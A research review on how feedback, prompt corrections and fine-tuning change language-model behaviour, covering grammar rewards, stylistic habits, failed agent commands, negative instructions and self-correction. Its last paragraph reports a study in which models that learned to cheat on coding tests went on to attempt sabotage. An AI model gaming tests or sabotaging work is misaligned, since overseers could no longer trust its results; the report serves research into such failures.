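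This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not check it. One could test it by removing reformulations from the reward model's training data and seeing whether the harm disappears.

The learner in this experiment also never saw the adults' replies. The reward model turned each reply into a number, so "Yes, he is a lion" became a high score for "He a lion", without the correction. The result is evidence against using agreement about meaning as a reward for grammar. It doesn't show whether the same replies would have helped as examples to imitate.

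In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) did let the learner see better wording. A student model, also based on GPT-2, and a fully trained teacher model each continued the same sentence from its first five tokens. A reward model scored both continuations by how advanced they looked for the student's stage of training. With ordinary training on one body of text, the student took about 870 steps to get halfway to its best predictions of common words. It took about 790 steps when it was also rewarded for its own attempts, about 400 with rewarded demonstrations from the teacher instead, and about 130 with both attempts and demonstrations.

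On a second body of text, rewarding the student's own attempts slightly slowed its learning. The full method's advantage was also smaller under stricter standards for counting a word as learned, at roughly 890 steps against 1,500 on the first body of text. The teacher had trained for 100,000 steps, so its demonstrations gave the student knowledge that judging the student's attempts could not have provided. Still, combining attempts with demonstrations usually worked better than demonstrations alone, which fits Saxton's finding that a correct form helps more after the learner has tried.

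### Better sentences without better judgements

None of the four natural kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' scores on minimal-pair tests, in which a model should prefer a sentence like "The dogs in the park are jumping" to "The dog in the park are jumping". Liu and colleagues used two collections of such pairs, BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro uses language suited to children.

According to Liu and colleagues, several other studies of interactive training had the same difficulty. One is *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), in which a speaker model plays a summarisation game with a more mature listener model and is rewarded for how well it communicates. The reward depends on meaning, and grammar matters only to the extent that it affects understanding.

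Liu and colleagues trained another, idealised reward model to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and this one did improve both the minimal-pair scores and the sentences that the models produced. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a small model's grammatical judgements if the reward is based directly on grammaticality. However, this reward model had learned from the same collections of sentences that the tests used, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

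A shift towards constructions that are hard to get wrong could explain why a model writes better sentences without getting better at telling good ones from bad. The examples from the model trained on structural alignment include "so that is a duck", "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". It also wrote "we are a good boy", which follows the same pattern but breaks the agreement between subject and noun. This looks more like reuse of a convenient pattern than a grasp of the rule. A few samples can't settle the matter, though, and narrower output doesn't rule out learning, since the idealised reward produced both the least varied vocabulary and the best test scores.

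The tests may also have measured the wrong errors. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of young children's errors leave out a required element, such as the subject in "Need some milk", but BLiMP and Zorro don't target omissions of this kind. Reinforcement learning only acts on errors a model makes, so it could reduce omissions without affecting the scores. However, the 40% figure comes from children's speech, and a model that learned from adults may make different errors. Liu and colleagues recommend first finding which errors both children and models make, then building tests for those.

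A third possibility is that models of this size generalise grammar poorly from any kind of evidence. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences containing invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, repeating each sentence up to 100 times. Their small models could learn how to use an invented word from a sentence identical to the test sentence, but for some grammatical rules they failed to learn it from sentences with the same structure and different words. These models had a different architecture from those of Liu and colleagues. But if models don't always generalise from correct examples to new wording, they seem even less likely to generalise from a single score for a whole utterance.

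### The "not X but Y" habit

Large commercial models seldom make grammatical errors, and complaints about the form of their writing are mostly about habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines a habit familiar to many readers, rejecting one description in order to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In classical rhetoric, epanorthosis means correcting oneself for effect. The figure is a fault only when a model uses it too often.

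Boggia counted the figure in English texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude models. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. Differences in the other five kinds of writing were not significant, and Boggia notes that even these two would not remain significant after a strict correction for making seven comparisons. The human speeches were also a century or more old. If the pattern is real, a penalty on every use would improve the models' speeches but make their informal answers even less like human writing.

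The experiments on reducing the habit were in Italian. In the simplest one, Boggia asked the Claude models for 72 texts. Half the prompts had an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the construction.

| Type of text | Uses per 10,000 words, ordinary prompt | With the added line | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
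| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

The reductions in speeches and essays were statistically significant, but the one in promotional texts was not. The two larger models stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest used it about half as often. The instruction brought the average close to the human rates that Boggia gives for Italian, about 14 for speeches and 12 for argument. That average is misleading because it combines two models that stopped using the figure with one that still used it often. The models also go back to using the figure as soon as someone omits the instruction.

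Boggia then tried two ways of training the habit out. The first was DPO, on 570 pairs of texts in which the preferred version expressed the same content plainly. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of the figure rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second was supervised fine-tuning of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the plain versions from 797 pairs. This cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, although nothing in the training marked the figure as wrong.

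The DPO run used fewer pairs, from an earlier version of the data, and Boggia reports no significance test for either result, so these results are not enough to conclude that examples work on habits of style and penalties don't. Likelihood displacement could explain the DPO run's failure, however, since a model probably represents two versions of a text with the same content in similar ways. Boggia did not track the probabilities that would show whether this happened.

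### Matching the human rate

Fine-tuning reduced the use of the figure to well below the human rate, which Boggia considers a fault. Self-correction can make a claim more precise, as in "he was running, or rather, walking briskly", and writers making an argument often need to reject one view before stating another. Boggia therefore argues that training should aim for the rate at which people use the figure in each kind of writing.

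This was possible to test because the fine-tuning method stores what the model learned in a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 weakens its effect.

| Strength of the adapter | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
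| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At a strength of 0.75, essays came close to the human rate of 12, but the figure had disappeared from speeches. Speeches would need a strength of about 0.4 to match human ones. Promotional texts got worse before they got better. Each cell includes only 12 texts, so some of the unevenness is probably chance, but no single strength suits all three kinds of writing.

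The case for matching human rates seems sound, but the measurement behind it is weak. Two annotators checked an early version of the Italian detector on 206 passages. In text written by models, 82% of the constructions it flagged were real uses of the figure. In human text, only 17% were, because people mostly use the same words to draw ordinary contrasts. If those percentages also apply to the rates above, a human rate of 12 includes only about 2 real uses, while a model tuned to a rate of 12 would have about 10. The model would appear to match human writers while using the figure five times as often. (This ignores the uses that the detector missed, which could change the ratio.)

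### Is form easier to correct?

Boggia reduced the use of a sentence pattern without any training. He generated six versions of each text and used a program that counts the pattern to pick the one with the fewest uses, which lowered the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Asking for a rewrite in affirmative language lowered it to zero. Neither method requires knowing whether the text is true, and in that sense errors of form are easier to correct because they are easier to detect.

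That advantage applies only to patterns that a program can match, and many faults of form can't be matched that way. The two annotators agreed only moderately better than chance on which passages really contained the figure (a score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A reader has to understand the surrounding argument to decide whether a correction is empty or useful. Grammar can also depend on meaning. "Need some milk" is an error if the speaker means "I need some milk", but a listener has to work out the intended meaning before noticing that the subject is missing.

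When an error is easy to detect, it is also easier to suppress than to remove. A model can pass a check on its wording by avoiding constructions it tends to get wrong, as the small models trained on caregiver-like rewards may have done.

When feedback is a single score, feedback on meaning can easily become feedback on form. Boggia thinks this is how models acquired the "not X but Y" habit. On this account, people comparing answers during training tend to prefer confident-sounding ones, so they reward emphatic phrasing while believing they are choosing the better answer. Boggia offers no measurement of raters' preferences, and the study did not compare models before and after this kind of training. The argument extends Juzek and Ward's work on overused words such as "delve". Their results were consistent with a role for human feedback but did not establish it as the cause.

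If Boggia is right, the raters give weak answers credit for sounding confident. This resembles the mistake that Liu and colleagues suspect in their reward for meaning, which gave faulty sentences credit because an adult had understood them. Scoring form and content separately would expose either problem, though the developers would still have to decide how to weigh the two scores.

Training against a turn of phrase can also change what a text says. A model trained not to write "the cause was not the drought but the tax" has to express the contrast some other way or drop it. Boggia calls this the main risk of the adapter and recommends checking that the content survives. The published results measure only how often the construction appears, and the evidence that the essays still made their arguments is Boggia's own reading of them.

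## Experiments with corrections given in the prompt

Boggia's extra line against "not X but Y" worked only while it was in the prompt. Any correction typed into a conversation has the same limit, because it leaves the weights unchanged and only adds text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it chooses the next token. The correction can suppress an error but not remove it from the model, and the next conversation starts without the correction unless someone repeats it or developers use the feedback to change the weights.

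Prompts also have a problem that training doesn't, because the wrong answer usually stays in the context, just above the correction. Language models tend to repeat text from their context, so discussing a mistake may encourage the model to repeat it as well as discourage it.

### Recording a failed command

The clearest measurements of this come from agents, programs in which a language model gets things done by writing commands. When a command fails, the program normally adds the command and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Esmail Gumaan measured whether this record makes the same command less likely. The measure is the corrective gain:

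gain = log *p*(failed command, before the attempt) − log *p*(failed command, with the failure on record)

A positive gain means the record makes the mistake less likely. The gain was negative for all six models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For commands in a simulated office with twelve tools, it averaged −17.4, or about −1 per token, so the record multiplied the odds of each token in the failed command by about 2.8.

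For a more familiar scale, Gumaan rescaled the probabilities of four commands (the failed one, the right one and two other wrong ones) to add up to one. The failed command's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced the exact failed command on none of the items before the attempt and on an average of 19% afterwards. The rate afterwards was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and 3% or less for the other three.

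Gumaan made the failed commands by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so that every model was shown the same errors rather than its own. The models were unlikely to write these commands beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a record of failure can introduce an error, but it does not directly show that such a record reinforces an error the model already makes regularly.

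### The command's text and the news that it failed

A record of a failed command contains both the command's text and a report that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan kept the command and varied the message after it, which reported failure, reported success or only acknowledged the command. Comparing the neutral acknowledgment with a prompt with no previous attempt gives the effect of the command's presence, and comparing the failure message with the neutral one gives the effect of the failure report.

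Having the command in the prompt raised its log-probability by 14.5 on average, which is 83% of the total increase. The failure message raised it by another 2.8 when it should have lowered it, perhaps because error messages often repeat the names of the tool and the argument. The models were slightly more likely to repeat a command after reading that it had failed than after reading that it had succeeded.

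In a second test, three of the models had to repair Python programs. The failure message did make the faulty program a little less likely, but the effect of having that program in the prompt was typically about 60 times as large.

Shortening the error message, or lengthening it to name the argument the model should have used, changed the log-probability of the model repeating the failed command by less than 0.3, which is within the measurement error. Quoting the failed command a second time in the message raised the log-probability by 0.7, and a second failure of the same command raised it by 3.3.

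### Which remedies worked

If the text of the failed command causes most of the harm, removing it should help. Gumaan replaced the command with a short description of what had gone wrong, such as a badly formatted argument, which eliminated 76% of the effect. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the command, not from explaining the error. An instruction not to repeat failed commands made no measurable difference.

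Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and make its own mistakes.

| Context after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Command and error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| Description without the command | 33% | 16% |
| Nothing (attempt deleted) | 33% | 80% |
| Command and error message, exact string blocked | 42% | 8% |
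| Description, exact string blocked | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the attempt was by far the worst option. The model always chose the most likely token, so it repeated the mistake when the program restored the context that had led to it. Random sampling would presumably have helped. Blocking the exact string worked best against repetition, but it also led to the padded command described earlier.

None of the methods that reliably reduced repetition helped the model solve more tasks. It still made other mistakes, such as writing prose instead of a command in 18% of its actions. The model did solve four more tasks when instructed not to repeat itself, even though the instruction's effect on repetition was within the margin of error, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

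### Larger models

The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, because leaving out a single model can move it to between 20 and 79 billion.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on a related problem. They gave each model a mathematics problem and another model's wrong solution, and asked it to check that solution before solving the problem itself. The table shows average accuracy on problems from four competitions.

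| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |

The two strongest models, both from 2025, lost only two or three points, which could be chance with just 60 problems. The open models lost far more.

Cheng and colleagues then told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Even with this warning, accuracy fell well below the level without a draft on every benchmark they report except one that mainly tests knowledge. On a number puzzle, where they could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts were also closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it.

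Uncorrected mistakes can affect strong commercial models too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Nobody in these conversations pointed out the mistake, so the experiment shows that larger models still copy mistakes, but it does not test whether feedback backfires in them.

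Reasoning before answering may protect models from the effects of their own earlier errors better than size does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their earlier ones, and that larger models were no less prone to this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which a mode that reasons at length eliminated the effect in Qwen3 models, but the tasks were simple lookups and running sums. On hard problems, reasoning at length did not fully protect the models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

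### Telling a model what not to say

A negative instruction names what the model should avoid, so it puts the unwanted text into the context even if the model has never written it. OpenAI's instruction against goblin metaphors is one example. Psychologists have found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more, and several studies have looked for the same effect in language models.

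Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, told chatbots to avoid one topic and talk about a similar one instead. For example, a chatbot for British students had to avoid American universities. They then gave the chatbots conversations that led towards the forbidden topic and counted how often their replies mentioned it.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
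|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

The instruction was useless for the two OpenHermes models, and slightly harmful for the smaller one, but it worked fairly well for GPT-4.

The extra training used about 162,000 artificial conversations in which a chatbot broke the rule in its last reply. The model that wrote the conversations also criticised that reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. Castricato and colleagues then applied DPO with the rewritten reply as the preferred answer. The test conversations used pairs of topics that were not in the training data, and without an instruction the trained models raised the topic as often as before. They had evidently learned to obey a prohibition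 rather than to avoid particular topics. The training therefore makes such instructions more effective in general, but someone still has to write the instruction each time.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, examined when such instructions fail. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, such as "The capital of France is ___", after an instruction not to use the obvious answer. Rana first measured *P*₀, the probability of that word without the instruction. The chance that the model used the forbidden word anyway was roughly

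σ(−2.95 + 2.76 *P*₀)

where σ is again the sigmoid function. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to use the word (*P*₀ below 0.2) and in 44% when it had been very likely to (0.8 or above). Even at the high end the instruction prevented more than half of the violations, so it was far from useless. But a systematic error is often an output that the model finds very likely, and those are the cases in which the instruction failed most.

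The white bear effect explains only a minority of these failures. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of them, lowered its probability noticeably but not enough in 40%, and changed it little in the remaining third. The instruction typically raised the probability only when the model had already been unlikely to use the word, and failures were rare in those cases. Rana also tested the popular explanation that models fail because they attend more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The models did attend more to the forbidden word in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

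Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound. In most of the nine open models they tested, a forbidden word was most likely right after the instruction and became less likely as they inserted more text. Their main measure compares a recent instruction with a distant one, so part of the rebound may just reflect how recently the word appeared. The most capable of the nine, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does compare forbidding a concept with merely mentioning it. A forbidden concept was easier to detect in a model's internal activity than one absent from the prompt, but harder to detect than one merely mentioned.

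Newer models can follow negative instructions very well when they have good alternatives. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using any of a list of related words. Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when it hadn't seen the list, and in 91% when the list was in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B reached 97% when it reasoned first and 72% when it did not.

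The difference from Rana's results probably comes from the task as well as the models. There are many ways to describe an object, but for the capital of France, every word except "Paris" is worse. Penalties in training also work best when the model's next-best choice is a good one.

Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words while the model was writing. This raised Gemma's compliance to between 96% and 98%, but GPT-OSS-20B made a different error instead. With the related words blocked, it more often used the word it was supposed to describe, especially when it did not reason first. The prompt had not explicitly forbidden that word.

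GPT-OSS-20B appears in several of these studies. It avoids listed words almost perfectly when it reasons, but a wrong draft cut its accuracy in mathematics by two thirds. One possible reason is that a model can check its text for a particular word much more easily than it can tell whether its reasoning has borrowed a flawed idea.

### Corrections that leave out the mistake

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) reports much better results from corrections in the prompt. The models had to plan routes through grids and mazes, and their routes often went through walls even though the prompt described where the walls were.

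The method builds up a list of corrections from practice problems. The model writes out its plan step by step, and a conventional program finds the first illegal move. Suppose the model tries to go east from the square (3,4), but there is a wall in the way. The program works out which moves are legal from that square and adds a short example to the prompt showing that one can go north or south from (3,4). After 60 practice problems the list is final, and the model gets no further feedback during the test.

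On an 8×8 grid with two rooms, DeepSeek V3 produced legal plans 89% of the time with corrections in the prompt and 40% with the same kind of prompt without them. The best other method, a majority vote among five attempts, reached 59%. About 2,000 characters of corrections also worked better than 20,000 characters of complete worked solutions, probably because the model would have got most steps in a complete solution right anyway.

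The gains were smaller on harder problems. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the share of legal plans rose from 19% to 46%, but only 20% of plans reached the goal. A correction about one illegal move doesn't help a model predict that a legal push will trap the box three moves later.

These corrections state the right answer and never show the wrong move, so they are not purely negative feedback, and they avoid the copying problem that Gumaan found. They might therefore work only because they are correct examples. Kumar and Cohen tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10×10 mazes by replacing the corrections with correct examples from randomly chosen squares. When the prompt included a map of the maze, the random examples did nearly as well as the corrections, with 52% legal plans against 59%. Without a map, they did far worse, with 8% against 32%. The model's mistakes were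 therefore most useful for finding out which information it lacked.

Corrections from 10×10 mazes also helped DeepSeek V3 on 15×15 mazes, where its success rate rose from 9% to 49% after 120 practice problems. To see whether corrections carry over between models, Kumar and Cohen gave DeepSeek's list to two Claude models. With a map, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 90% legal plans and Haiku 68%, but the experiment didn't include the same prompt without corrections, so the size of the gain is unknown. A partial comparison is possible for Haiku without a map, where it produced 29% legal plans with DeepSeek's corrections, 32% with its own and 8% with random examples.

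The quality of the corrections mattered too. When Kumar and Cohen randomly corrupted half of them, Haiku's rate of legal plans fell from 57% to 36%. The rate was about as low (35%) when a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections.

### Errors in a model's own output

The planner's corrections came from a program that knew the rules. A model may also know enough to correct a mistake itself but fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by showing models the same error in two places. In one, the error was in the user's message ("What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3."). In the other, the model's own reply began with "The answer is 3", and the model had to continue from there.

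If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The models recovered from a smaller share of errors in their own replies than of the same errors in the user's message. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that do not reason at length. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

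Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "Wait" contains even less information than "Wrong" because it doesn't indicate that there is a mistake, so the models must already have been able to fix these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while in two large collections written by reasoning models it contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%.

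Models may miss their own errors because of where the errors appear rather than because the errors are their own. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can naturally disagree there, whereas an error in the model's own reply comes partway through it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences. If the fresh start matters most, a user who replies "that's wrong" already provides much of the benefit.

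Tsui had planted most of the errors, and many were trivial. When models were shown mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11%. For the rest, a prompt to look again would probably not have been enough, and the models would have needed to learn what was wrong.

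## Tests of whether a correction reaches new cases

In Tsui's experiments, fine-tuning on mistakes followed by corrections made models much better at fixing planted errors, but that doesn't show they would fix their own. Whether a correction carries over to new cases is always a question, because developers can train on only a small sample of the cases they care about. A correction undergeneralises if the model keeps making the error in cases the training left out, such as other kinds of task, and overgeneralises if the model changes its behaviour where nothing was wrong. It can also strengthen a different error.

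### Training on the tests

Researchers can measure undergeneralisation by deciding beforehand what to leave out of the training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, did this with BERT, a 2018 language model, and published test suites. Each group of tests checks one ability, such as recognising that a negated compliment is negative ("The movie was not good"), and related groups form a class, such as negation or fairness. There are three types of test. Some have a fixed right answer, some require the answer to stay the same after an irrelevant change such as a typo, and some require it to shift in a given direction.

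The researchers trained models on ordinary data and then on the suites, holding back one group, one class or one type of test at a time. The table shows the results for judging whether a text is positive or negative. (The pass rates are worked out from the published scores, which combine each pass rate with accuracy on ordinary data.)

| | Ordinary data only | Then tests only | Then tests mixed with ordinary data |
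|---|---|---|---|
| New tests from groups used in training | 61% | 100% | 97% |
| Tests from a group held back | 61% | 91% | 89% |
| Tests from a class held back | 61% | 80% | 72% |
| Tests of a type held back | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Accuracy on ordinary film reviews | 92% | 82% | 91% |

The benefit shrank as new cases became less like the old ones and disappeared on a new type of test. Someone looking only at the first row would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

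The methods worked better for judging sentiment than for reading comprehension, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. In reading comprehension, none of them significantly improved results on classes of tests held back from training. Training on the tests alone also lowered the share of exactly right answers to ordinary questions from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models had learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. An answer that never changes passes every test that requires it to stay the same when a typo is added. When ordinary questions were mixed into the training, the share of exactly right answers stayed at 83.4%.

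The same training can also generalize too little on one test and too much on another. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained only on pairs of the first kind can learn that the order of names never matters and so get the second kind wrong.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

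Newer and larger models than BERT show a similar gap. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to detect and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

Four fifths of the training solutions contained no errors. A program inserted one to four errors into each of the others. It might change the sum in 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 to 106,252, then add the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. The models learned to produce the announcement and the correction, but not the error.

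Afterwards, Wu and colleagues gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error and let them continue. The errors came either from the program or from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the program's errors but only 8% of the copy's. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the program's errors and 20% of the copy's. Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the copy's errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the program's. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong step. The training raised final accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for two of the models and nothing for the third.

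Wu and colleagues checked whether the planted errors were realistic. They took 100 multiplication errors from each model and ran the error-planting program 10,000 times on the step where the model had gone wrong. The program reproduced the exact error at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. The training therefore covered the kinds of mistake the models made, but the models still learned to correct only planted ones.

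A model can probably detect planted errors because most of them fall on steps it would have got right, so the written step differs from the one it would have produced. There is no such difference when the error is its own. If so, part of the improvement Tsui measured may also be limited to planted errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning succeeds at self-correction because it acts on errors the model itself makes. That seems plausible, but they did not run reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

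### Feedback applied where it was not meant

Written feedback often fails in the opposite way, by changing answers it shouldn't affect. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" should have no effect on messages to friends. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 such instructions, half of them written by GPT-4, and tried several ways of getting Mistral-7B to follow them. They compared the model's answers with and without the feedback. In the table, a 1 in the first column would mean that the model followed every instruction much better than before, and a 0 in the second would mean that nothing else changed.

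| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO, with revised answers preferred to original ones | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

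The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it was relevant, and the model still changed its other answers a great deal. Asking it to reason first halved the unwanted change but also made it follow the feedback less often where it should have. DPO did worst. Its training pairs came only from prompts where the feedback applied, so nothing in the loss kept the model's other answers in place. (The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the second counts changes in either direction.)

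C3PO, the remedy that Stephan and colleagues propose, adds examples of where the feedback does not apply. GPT-4 first writes prompts that fall under the instruction and others that nearly do. If the instruction is to answer specific Python questions with code only, "How can I implement backprop in Python?" falls under it, and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is a near miss. The model answers all of them, along with a set of unrelated prompts, and revises only the answers that should change. It then trains on

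loss = DPO(revised over original answers) + λ₁ · imitation(unrelated prompts) + λ₂ · imitation(near misses)

where both imitation terms train the model to reproduce its own original answers. The balance is delicate. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less and barely reduced the spillover. Training the model to match its entire original probability distribution on the other prompts, and not just its original answers, also weakened the correction.

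The results show that a model can learn when a correction applies if the training data include both cases where it does and cases where it doesn't. They are less informative about unforeseen cases, because the test prompts, though new, came from the same GPT-4 categories as the training prompts. GPT-4 also scored most of the answers.

### Reducing one error and strengthening another

A correction can work on every case it was meant for and still make the model worse on others. The best measurements of this come from image classifiers, because researchers can control which misleading cues the training images contain.

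Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of images in which a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object beside the car, such as a stop sign or a cow, independently matched it in 95%. They then applied existing methods that reweight or resample the images to reduce a model's reliance on a cue, using labels for one cue or both. The last three columns show how many percentage points accuracy dropped when cues matched the wrong type of car.

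| Method | Cue labelled | Accuracy on images like the training set | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighting (gDRO) | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting (gDRO) | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Reweighting (gDRO) | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Resampling (SUBG) | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
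| Resampling (SUBG) | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Resampling (SUBG) | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

All four methods that Li and colleagues tested this way reduced reliance on the labelled cue but increased reliance on the other. All four also made the model more accurate when both cues were misleading, so correcting one cue had some benefit.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a simple model in which cues that point to the right answer add to a total and misleading cues subtract from it. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the shape of the car has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 4. If only the background misleads, the total is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, and the classifier is right. Training that removes its reliance on the object also removes what was offsetting the misleading background, so the total falls to 2 −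 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong. If both the background and the object mislead, the same correction changes the total from −5 to −1, which is still wrong but closer. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a cue never makes the worst case worse, although it can make results worse for particular groups of images.

Real networks behaved similarly. In bird photographs with two misleading cues, a background and a watermark, training against the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group of images still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and it reached 98.2% when the training covered both cues. In another experiment, Alavi put eight artificial cues into pictures of cats and dogs and trained against four of them. The network did not learn to ignore the other four, and its accuracy fell by 42 points on images where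 only those cues were misleading.

Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training a separate final layer for each cue and letting the network choose among them. With this method, accuracy on the car images dropped by no more than six points, whichever cues were misleading. They also report the trade-off on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where standard classifiers associate Chinese watermarks with cardboard boxes. The evidence there is weaker. Training against reliance on texture increased one measure of the watermark's influence from 30 to 36 points, but that measure depends on the 50 test images of boxes, so the increase amounts to three images.

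Their remedy works only for cues that someone has already identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such methods, points out that the usual evaluation has the same limitation, since it checks whether a model avoids the known cue but not what the model relies on instead. Similarly, a search for the error "goed" would miss "wented".

### Corrections that hold only in one kind of task

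A correction made to a language model in one setting may not carry over to another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had learned to cheat on the tests in coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely, for instance by attempting sabotage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with chat-style prompts produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. Training with feedback on more varied prompts was effective, which suggests that the problem was the narrow range of prompts rather than feedback itself.

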